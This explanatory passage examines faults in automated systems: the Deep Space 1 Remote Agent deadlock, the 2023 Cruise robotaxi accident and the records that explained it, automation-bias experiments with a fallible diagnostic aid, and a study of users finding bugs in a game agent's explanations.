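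According to Bernard and colleagues, the telemetry immediately showed that the agent had stopped executing its plan in an unexpected way. The team knew that the agent was still running, and could rule out both an abandoned plan and a single missing command. A JPL status report, published by SpaceDaily as *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), also stated that some of the software was still operating but the part that issued commands had stopped.

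One display that showed progress through the plan did not account for lost packets, and during the experiment it gave some wrong results about which steps the agent had completed. Another display checked the packet numbers for gaps, which let the team tell an event that had not happened from one whose report had not arrived.

The executive still accepted low-level commands, so the team used them to get more information before ending the run. By late afternoon, about ten hours after the missing shutdown, the team had found the error in the code. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* credits the agent with providing all the clues, and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of its developers, as saying that it provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. But the technical accounts describe people reading the telemetry and querying the executive, and don't mention Livingstone diagnosing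 the stall.

### Two threads waiting for each other

The executive ran as several threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them worked together by sending each other signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, show the faulty code, in which one thread repeated this cycle:

1. Compare the number of signals received so far with the number last recorded.
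2. If there has been no new signal, sleep until the next one arrives.
3. Record the new number, do the work, and send a signal to the other thread.

The comparison in step 1 was meant to keep the thread from sleeping through a signal that came while it was busy. But the processor could switch threads between steps 1 and 2. If the other thread sent its signal in that gap, the first thread missed it and went to sleep, because it had already checked and found no new signal. The other thread then waited for the signal from step 3, which could not come until the first thread woke up.

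A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which threads run, and a deadlock occurs when threads wait for each other forever. Steps 1 and 2 needed to be in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other thread can interrupt.

This was a controller fault caused by a programming error, not by corrupted software. The code mishandled one rare sequence of events. Restarting the agent would have cleared the deadlock but left the error in place.

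### Why testing had missed it

The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of these races on the ground, nor in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed. But 3,000 races without a deadlock would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance was below about 1 in 1,000 per race. That bound applies in flight only if the threads' timing was the same as on the ground, and thread timing is very sensitive to what else the computer is running.

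The team had also concentrated its formal tests on the models of the spacecraft, expecting them to exercise the underlying code as a side effect. The test computers most like the spacecraft's own were scarce and could not run faster than real time, so the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

Model checking had already found the same mistake elsewhere in the executive. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that works through every order in which threads can take their turns. They had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, but each run of the checker then took at most 20 seconds. It found five errors, including a check and a wait that were not enclosed in a critical section. The study was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve the software, and it ended before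 the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

After the stall, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund and colleagues the executive's code and challenged them to find the error. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines on a Friday afternoon. By Sunday morning, another group had built a simplified model of those lines, in which a model checker found the deadlock. It helped that they knew the fault involved communication between two processes, and that members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

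A model checker is better than a replay for this kind of fault. If the team had replayed the episode on the ground, the threads would almost certainly have run in a harmless order, and the agent would have shut the engine down on time.

### Flying on without a patch

The team had met about 70 per cent of its objectives when it stopped the first run. It wrote a patch for the deadlock and designed a new six-hour run to cover the rest, then tested both overnight in about ten hours. The Deep Space 1 project accepted the new run but rejected the patch as insufficiently tested. Any fix alters software that has already passed testing, so a known bug that the team can avoid may be safer than new code. A review board had applied the same reasoning before the flight, when it turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10.

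The project also relied on the ground tests as evidence that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. One stall in 300 hours of ground tests and 20 hours of flight would imply a chance of about 2 per cent. The flight hours alone would imply about 26 per cent, although a single event is weak evidence for any rate. The decision was reasonable even at the higher figure, because the first stall had done no harm, operators could shut the agent down with one command, and the team had tested a procedure for meeting most of its remaining objectives if the deadlock recurred.

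The deadlock did not recur on 21 May, but a different real fault appeared. As the engine was starting up, a message about its state was lost between the flight software and the agent. Without that confirmation, the executive stopped sending start-up commands, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response to the information it had received. But the agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state.

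This was an interface fault, like the shop's stale cache. Using the telemetry, the team quickly traced it to a missing message, but could not establish whether it was never sent or never received. If the monitoring software had repeated its values periodically, the next message would have corrected the error. The discrepancy was harmless, and the agent completed the run.

### Outside Livingstone's models

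Livingstone's models covered the ion engine, switches, thrusters, valves, sensors, data bus and other hardware. They did not include the planner, the executive or Livingstone itself. The planner modeled some of the agent's own operation, such as the time it would need for its next plan, but diagnosis did not use this. The unknown mode applied only to components in the models, so it could not account for faults in the agent itself.

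Livingstone also had no discrepancy to diagnose during the stall, because the agent had commanded the engine to thrust and the engine was thrusting. As with the car that braked for a road sign, checking whether the plant obeyed its commands could not reveal the fault.

Engineers could have added the executive to the models, with "stalled" as one of its modes. Livingstone would then have needed evidence of the executive's progress, such as when it last finished a step and when the next was due. It would also have needed another way to act on the diagnosis, because it passed its recommended repairs to the executive, which had stalled. The flight software and the operators, both outside the agent, could still shut it down.

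Separate heartbeats are most useful when one part of an agent crashes, because that part's heartbeat stops while the others continue. They are less reliable for detecting a stall. On 18 May the executive was still responding to low-level commands, so one of its working threads could have kept sending a heartbeat while the plan made no progress. Sending a message only when a step finishes avoids this problem, but the messages have to be compared with a schedule. During a long engine burn, a healthy executive may have no finished step to report for hours, and it looks the same as a stalled one until the shutdown is due.

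## The Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023 and the records that explained it

Livingstone missed the stall on Deep Space 1 because its models covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the agent. In a robotaxi accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the car's diagnostic software registered a fault but misidentified it as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and a wheel was spinning on the leg of a pedestrian trapped under the car.

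The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in the city. At about 9.29 pm, with nobody on board, it set off from a traffic light next to a Nissan with a human driver. On the far side of the junction, a woman crossing against the pedestrian signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which also hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She was severely injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

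Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and then released. Its annex is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the car, its maintenance records and its logs. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the report and the annex in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their findings against Cruise are therefore more reliable than those in its favour.

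### What the car recorded

Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The software detects the pedestrian, classifies her correctly and starts tracking her | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
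| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −2.0 | Tracking of the pedestrian becomes intermittent | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of contact | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates | Moving |
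| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state | Moving |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The accident raises two separate questions of cause: why the car hit the pedestrian, and why it moved again afterwards.

### The first collision

A deep-learning model in the car predicted how other road users would move. While the pedestrian was in its lane, the car more than doubled its speed, because the model predicted she would be out of the way in time. That prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

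About 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. The planning software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software kept losing track of her and eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided all contact with the pedestrian if it had braked at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane. The car braked 0.53 seconds after that moment. Whether this delay counts as a controller fault depends on which reference controller the car is compared with, as in the tank example when engineers swapped controllers.

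Exponent used a human driver as the reference. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit the pedestrian only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A human driver would probably have hit her too, so by this standard the cause was outside the car. But a controller that braked the moment she entered the lane would have stopped in time, and if that is the reference, the car's slow response was part of the cause.

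Koopman prefers the stricter standard because the industry commonly promotes automated cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than human drivers. He also criticises Exponent for switching between standards, for example by citing the car's confident prediction to excuse its acceleration, but human limits to excuse its late braking.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the Nissan struck her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the second collision. Unless a redacted passage explains the discrepancy, the stopping-distance calculation suggests that the robotaxi could have avoided her.

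### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response according to the estimated severity, which depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. In this case, after a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A side impact counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of traffic.

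The collision-detection software used the latest tracking data from the car's lidars (laser sensors) to work out where the impact had occurred. By then, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and selected the pullover.

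The car was already in the outermost lane, so the pullover should have required no movement. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

On this account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so in terms of the replay tests, the failure needed both errors. Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The counterfactual test does not support that ranking, but one reason for it is that with a perfect map and the same accident in an inner lane, the misclassification would still have made the car drive off. Koopman adds that map errors are inevitable, so the software has to cope with them.

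Recognising the person would not have prevented the pullover if the car had still got the person's location wrong, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. After the accident, however, Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was mainly concerned that the car had not distinguished a person from an object underneath it.

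Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, also attributes the pullover to the side-impact classification, but does not mention the map. According to the filing, the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. As the tank example showed, a successful repair alone does not prove a controller fault. But the filing also states that pulling over was not the desired response to such a collision, so the software failed by its designers' own standard.

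Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower rate. One accident isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

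### The wheel sensor that had not failed

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet but ended after 20. According to Quinn Emanuel, quoted in The Autopian, it ended because the left rear wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, which led a diagnostic to indicate a failed wheel-speed sensor. Exponent describes the same event as an accumulated offset between that wheel's rotation and the others', and found no evidence of a failed sensor. The wheel speeds were measured correctly, but the diagnosis of a failed sensor was wrong.

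The difference in wheel speeds is a residual, like those in the tank example. It grows when a sensor is faulty, but also when a wheel really is turning at a different speed, so the residual alone cannot distinguish the two. Cruise defined a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures", meaning failures of the car's own systems. Under that definition, the car could register a person under a wheel only as a hardware fault.

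The car had other evidence that could have distinguished between them. It had detected a collision less than six seconds earlier. Its wide-angle left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Traction control had activated two seconds before the car entered the degraded state. A rule that treated any wheel disturbance soon after a collision as a sign that a person might be under the car could have stopped it at that point. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

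The wrong diagnosis still led the car to stop, because Cruise's software chose its response by how much driving ability the car had left, regardless of what had caused the loss. The scheme had five levels. At level 3, the car would pull over to a safe place; at level 4, it would slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas; and at level 5, it would stop quickly in its lane.

Exponent writes that the degraded state caused an immediate stop. Koopman notes that the car took another three seconds to stop, which fits the gradual slowing prescribed at level 4. If the software had ranked the supposed sensor fault one level lower, the prescribed response would have been to pull over, which the car was already doing.

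### What people knew, and when

The car had no continuous remote supervisor, but contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona could connect to it after an incident. Within seconds, the car sent them a three-second clip of the collision. According to Koopman, they had live video and audio within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

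Both statements come from a Cruise employee's interview notes, because neither operator gave Quinn Emanuel an interview. Cruise's chief operating officer wrote in a message, quoted in Luu's notes on the investigation, that the car moved before the remote connection was made. In either version, the operators had no chance to prevent the movement. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, even if it blocked traffic.

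The rest of the evidence reached Cruise in stages.

| Time | Record | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 9.32 pm | 14-second video | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the Cruise car's path |
| 10.17 pm | Contractors at the scene, one taking over 100 photographs and videos | Blood and skin on the road, showing that the car had moved after the impact |
| 3.45 am | An engineer's reading of the remote assistance data | The car had stopped, then driven on for one or two car lengths |
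| 6.28 am | 45-second video from nine cameras | The dragging |
| About noon | A chart of the car's movements | The sequence of stop, restart and final stop |
| November | The recall filing | The side-impact classification |
| December | Exponent's analysis | The lidars' blocked view and the map error |

Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan's role at 12.53 am. The 45-second video was ready at 2.14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify staff until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. Apart from the photographs and videos taken at the scene, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night. This finding does not cover the remote operators, because they were contractors.

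The first explanations were also unreliable. On the morning after the accident, Cruise staff prepared to tell the regulators that they had found no fault in the car's response. They said the car had moved a second time because remote assistance had characterised the accident as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. But the software had started the pullover before the remote operators connected, so their description cannot have triggered it.

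According to Luu, Cruise's chief executive Kyle Vogt suggested simulating what the Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position. The simulation might have shown that the Nissan's driver could have avoided the pedestrian. It would not have tested the Cruise car's own response, because it would have replaced the Nissan's driver, not the Cruise car's controller.

### Sorting the causes

| Contribution | Origin | Record that supports it |
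|---|---|---|
| The Nissan throws the pedestrian into the lane | None in the Cruise car (disturbance) | Camera video and the tracks of both |
| The car brakes too late to avoid her | Controller fault: works as designed, wrong for the situation | Logged commands and the stopping-distance calculation |
| The software classifies a frontal impact as a side impact | Controller fault: works as designed, wrong for the situation | The classification, compared with lidar data and video |
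| The map has the lane edge mislabelled | Closest to an interface fault, since false information reaches the controller | The map, compared with the car's actual position |
| The software reports a failed wheel sensor | No sensor fault; wrong diagnosis | Wheel speeds, video and the search for hardware failures |

The second row is a controller fault only under the stricter of the two standards. The car's blocked view of the pedestrian is not a sensor fault, because the lidars detected what was visible from where they were mounted. The collision software relied on them for a position they could not supply.

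Exponent reports no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. A camera malfunction had to be ruled out because the car had requested a recalibration of its right front camera that morning. Technicians cleaned the sensor and ran calibration tests, and the car was not in a degraded state just before the collision. Koopman takes Exponent's finding as a sign that developers have to look for functional insufficiencies as well as malfunctions.

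Exponent relied on documents and data from Cruise that it could not guarantee were complete, and it did not have time to evaluate every part of the software. The published parts of its report do not describe rerunning an archived copy of the software to check the logged outputs, which would have directly tested for corruption. The recall is indirect evidence against corruption in this one car, because Cruise listed all 950 copies of the software as defective.

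### What crash reports establish

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes that caused injury or property damage if an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. This establishes whether the automation was, or had recently been, in control, but not which part failed. The company must also describe what happened before, during and after the crash, so the quality of the record depends on what the company chooses to write.

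Cruise filed its first report within a day and an update about a week later, and left the dragging out of both. A paralegal drafted the first report, and two senior employees approved the draft. In the update, Cruise stated that it had nothing new to report, although more than 100 employees had known of the dragging since the morning after the accident. Cruise did not add until its third report, in November, that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". Readers of the first two reports would have had little reason to look for a fault in the car's behaviour after the collision.

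Crash reports also miss incidents in which nobody gets hurt. After two crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It also used two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

On the morning after the accident, NHTSA sent questions that were more specific than the reporting form's general request for a description. The agency asked how the car had steered, accelerated and braked before and after the impact, where the software had predicted the pedestrian would go, and whether the software or the remote staff could tell that she was trapped. In the meeting that followed, Cruise's representative answered that both the remote staff and the sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian. This was literally true of the sensors, since a camera had recorded her legs, but the answer omitted that the software had failed to use what the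 camera recorded.

The DMV asked for video from nine cameras, from 60 seconds before the contact until the police had the car disabled. That video would show the dragging, but not the side-impact classification, the map error or the supposed sensor fault. Finding those requires the software's internal records, along with the map and settings in use at the time. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, it made a root-cause analysis one of the conditions for reinstating it.

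All these records came from the company under investigation. An outside recording can provide a check, as the second gauge did for the tank. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used a school's surveillance camera and the car's own cameras to reconstruct a crash in a school zone. A student had left a queued vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the one in front, while an automated car approached at 17 mph. Investigators can use an outside camera to see when a pedestrian started to move and the car's cameras to see when she came into view. Comparing both times with the car's log would help them tell a blocked view from a slow response.

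### How a cause becomes a label

Field statistics on automated cars often divide failures into software and hardware, but the records of this accident show how much the label depends on who assigns it. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the field for describing the cause contains only "NR". NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists the component as self-driving software. But Exponent had found no software faults, and the car's own diagnostic had indicated a failed sensor.

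A count based on the recall would therefore add one software defect, one based on Exponent's summary would add none, and one based on the car's diagnostic would add a hardware failure. The first two are compatible because NHTSA's label identifies the part that Cruise had to change, while Exponent was looking for departures from the software's intended operation. The third is wrong, but a reader couldn't tell that from the diagnostic message alone.

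None of the three labels records the map error or the lidars' blocked view. To compare software and hardware failures across a fleet, an engineer would need to know who assigned each label, what definition they used, and whether anyone had checked the label against the logs. Without that information, the engineer could not tell whether a change in the proportions came from the cars or from the labelling.

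## Experiments in which people look for the fault

A wrong label such as "failed wheel-speed sensor" does most harm when people accept it without checking it against other evidence. Researchers have measured how often that happens. In one series of experiments, students supervised a simulated life-support system using a diagnostic program that was occasionally wrong. In another study, strategy-game players searched a game-playing agent's explanations for errors in its reasoning.

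### A life-support system with a fallible aid

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurs. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses a version in which nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors. When one does, a red light comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the subsystem by hand. After a wrong choice, the light stays red and manual control continues until the participant orders the right repair.

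A diagnostic aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each fault has its own pattern of readings, as in the tank's table of signatures, and two to four readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the right readings still leave two possible faults. To choose between them, the participant has to change something in the system and watch the response, as the operator did to tell the tank's blocked valve from its leak.

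The readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for only 10 seconds, so the researchers could measure checking from the software's log of every click. They worked out in advance which readings and interventions each diagnosis required, and scored each participant on the share of these steps completed between the alarm and the first repair order. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so they could not give the diagnosis their full attention.

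### Following a false diagnosis

The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. After a day of training, one group worked without the aid, AFIRA. For the second group, AFIRA gave only a diagnosis. For the third it added a list of actions, and for the fourth it also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers told everyone with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

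The diagnostic aid AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. Of the 42 participants with the aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the false diagnosis. In the group without the aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were good enough to identify it. The amount of help the aid gave made no significant difference. Six people followed the false diagnosis in the group that received only diagnoses, seven in the group with lists of actions, and five in the group with automatic repairs.

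The aid still prevented more mistakes than it caused. Participants diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly with the aid and about 91 per cent without it. Over all 19 faults, that works out at about 0.4 mistakes per person with the aid and 1.7 without it. If 43 per cent of people followed each false diagnosis, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before it did more harm than good. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. An aid that fails mainly on rare and dangerous faults could do net harm at a much lower error rate.

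Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which an aid told pilots whether ice was forming on the wings or the tailplane. The pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but did worse with it when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid's errors did more harm when it also recommended a response.

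### People who checked and still agreed

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on an automated aid's advice instead of thoroughly analyzing the available information. Many participants skipped the checks, but others looked at every reading they needed to test the aid's false diagnosis and followed it anyway.

The table compares the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues with an earlier one, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. The last two columns divide up the people who followed the false diagnosis.

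| Experiment | Participants with the aid | Followed the false diagnosis (%) | Of these, skipped a necessary check (%) | Of these, made every necessary check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74 | 80 | 20 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 42 | 43 | 39 | 61 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 88 | 12.5 | 55 | 45 |

In the study by Bahner and colleagues, participants who followed the aid's false diagnosis had checked its earlier diagnoses less thoroughly than those who rejected it. Over the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 per cent for those who later rejected the false diagnosis.

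In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants completed 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks while the aid was right. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, participants who followed it had checked about as much as those who rejected it. But those who rejected it spent longer on the readings when they contradicted the diagnosis, while those who followed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right.

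The second experiment tested whether these people had taken in what they saw. It used 88 engineering students and the version of AFIRA that carries out repairs. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final, false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant had to report which readings they had opened and what those readings showed.

Eleven participants accepted the aid's diagnosis, and six of them skipped a necessary reading. Of the five who opened all the necessary readings, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he followed it anyway and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

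Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The direct evidence for it comes from four people, and a memory test cannot fully distinguish people who never noticed the low flow from people who noticed it, made a decision and later remembered the flow as fitting that decision. The timing data from the first experiment make it more likely that people never noticed, because noticing a contradiction would probably have made them pause.

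The result also means that an activity log showing the supervisor opened the right screen before approving a repair is weak evidence that the supervisor assessed what was on it. Software could require the supervisor to type in the value, which is hard to do without reading it. AutoCAMS required this only for carbon dioxide, as a side task, so the experiments do not show whether this requirement would have prevented the errors.

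### How much the aid should do

People skipped more checks as the checks got harder. While the aid was right, participants in the first experiment completed 97.6 per cent of the steps for diagnoses that needed two readings, but 91.1 per cent for those that also needed an intervention. The group whose aid carried out the repairs was the most likely to skip the interventions. A person who skips the intervention accepts the aid's choice between the two remaining candidates.

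An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) suggested the opposite. It compared three levels of support in a similar atmosphere-control task. At the lowest level, a computerised guide helped the operator search for the fault. At the middle level, the program diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and at the highest it also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. In a tenth of the trials, the support failed completely. Operators then took longer to identify faults, and those used to the middle level slowed down more than those used to the highest. The operators at the highest level had spent more of their time assessing faults because they were freed from carrying out the recovery.

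Manzey and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the veto. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the program always waited for a fixed time before it acted, so an operator gained nothing by agreeing quickly. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the repair started as soon as the participant confirmed it, and the group with automatic repairs confirmed in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two groups. If that explanation is right, a fixed waiting time would be an easy way to encourage checking where the plant can tolerate the delay. Practice effects also complicated the earlier experiment, so it isn't conclusive.

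In the last part of their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away. Participants still diagnosed faults as well as before. But those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than they had been at the start, while the other two groups had improved. A supervisor who can still identify a fault may therefore be out of practice at controlling the plant during the repair.

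### Training with the aid's mistakes

The second experiment also tested whether people check better once they have seen the aid make a mistake. For half of the 88 participants, the first diagnosis was false. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final one that was false.

| Earlier false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total who followed the final one |
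|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

One early mistake by the aid reduced the share of people misled from 20 to 5 per cent. The researchers had warned all the participants that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing the mistake had an effect that the warning alone did not.

The number of correct diagnoses people saw before the false one made no significant difference. Five people in the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses followed the false one, compared with six in the groups that saw 5. If reliable service makes people careless, the groups that saw 20 should have done worse. However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and a run of 20 is short compared with the service record of a good industrial system.

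*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports on the same 88 people and adds that each had to pass a 45-minute test of their diagnostic skills before taking part. That could be one reason only 20 per cent of participants without an early failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with 43 per cent in the first experiment, where the training ended with a questionnaire. Better knowledge of the plant may make a contradictory reading easier to notice.

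In the study by Bahner and colleagues, seeing the aid make one kind of mistake prepared people for that kind but not for another. Half the participants trained with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults, while the other half were only told that failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18 per cent of the first group overlooked it too, against 80 per cent of the second. At the next missed fault, the figures were 18 and 22 per cent, so the second group seems to have learned from a single real miss what the first had learned in training.

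But practice with missed faults had no effect on how people treated a false diagnosis. The aid gave one at the end of the session, after missing two faults for every participant, and 74 per cent still followed it. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by their group, in which the training included false diagnoses. Those participants later checked the diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault.

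Bahner and colleagues conclude that operators can distinguish between parts of an automated system that differ in reliability, but training has to include failures of each main function. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who has practised only with broken valves and sensors may be poorly prepared for a network that issues bad commands to working equipment, although no AutoCAMS experiment tested this.

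### Trust after a fault

Participants in the second experiment also rated their trust in AFIRA on a scale from 1 to 10. Trust fell sharply after an early false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust recovered. People who had seen an early mistake completed 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks over the whole session, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. A supervisor's stated trust in an aid may therefore not indicate how carefully that person checks it.

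Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how plant faults change operators' trust in an automatic controller, rather than in a diagnostic aid. Manzey and colleagues cite the 1992 study for the finding that even a single failure can considerably reduce trust, and say that the slow recovery they saw with AFIRA agrees with it.

When the fault is in the plant, a loss of trust in the controller may be misplaced. For example, if a weak pump makes the process drift, the operator may blame the controller and switch to manual, although the pump is just as weak under manual control. The operator's trust rating alone would not show whether the controller was at fault.

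Evidence is mixed on whether distrust spreads from one part of a system to another. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that it does, but Bahner and colleagues point out that participants in their own study became wary of the aid's alarms without becoming warier of its diagnoses. Both functions belonged to the same program. An operator might find it easier to judge a pump and its controller separately, because they are visibly different things, or harder, because the control loop mixes their effects.

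### Searching an agent's reasoning for errors

AutoCAMS participants had an alarm that signalled when something was wrong and an aid that suggested a diagnosis. Participants in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) had neither, and the faults were in the AI agent itself.

The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI. They watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II. Each side buys buildings that produce troops, which fight in two separate lanes to destroy the other side's bases. The agent chooses its moves by looking ahead. One neural network predicts the state of the game after both sides have moved, and another estimates the chance of winning from a predicted state.

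The explanation showed part of this search as a tree. For five of the 20 moves the agent had examined, participants could see the opponent's expected reply, the predicted state, one further round of moves and the estimated chance of winning.

The tree contained ten bugs, five at each of two points in the game. All had arisen naturally during training, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because pilot participants had rarely found the subtler ones. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain its health, which the rules do not allow. In another, it predicted that a single new building would give its opponent two units of a type that the opponent could produce only one at a time. In a third, it predicted a win from a state in which its own base had already been destroyed.

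These are controller faults, although the networks compute as trained. The prediction network is the controller's model of the plant, so participants could test it against the rules of the game without knowing anything about neural networks. Engineers similarly checked BCOOLER's predictions against what cooling experts expected.

### With and without a review procedure

Both groups saw the same game and the same explanations. The 32 people in the comparison group marked and described problems in any order they liked. The other 33 followed a procedure called AAR/AI, which adapts the after-action review that the US Army devised for debriefing soldiers. They had to write down what the agent had just done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then went through the explanation one row at a time and answered similar questions about every problem they found, which they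 could also label in their own words.

| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problem reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (%) | 23 | 8 |
| Precision (%) | 18 | 12 |

Recall is the share of the available credit that a participant earned for the ten bugs. Half the credit for each bug is for marking the right place, and half is for describing the bug. Precision is the credit earned divided by the number of reports. It differs from the share of reports that were true, because a repeat report of a bug that has already earned full credit lowers the score, and a report that marks the right place but describes the problem wrongly still earns half the credit. The study gives no separate count of false reports.

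The averages still give a rough idea of the trade-off. Participants averaged 13.2 reports and credit worth 2.3 bugs with the procedure, compared with 6.3 reports and 0.8 bugs without it. The procedure roughly tripled the useful findings, but it also doubled the excess of reports over findings, from about 5.5 to 10.9 per person. An engineer would have to follow up about six reports for each bug's worth of credit, instead of about eight.

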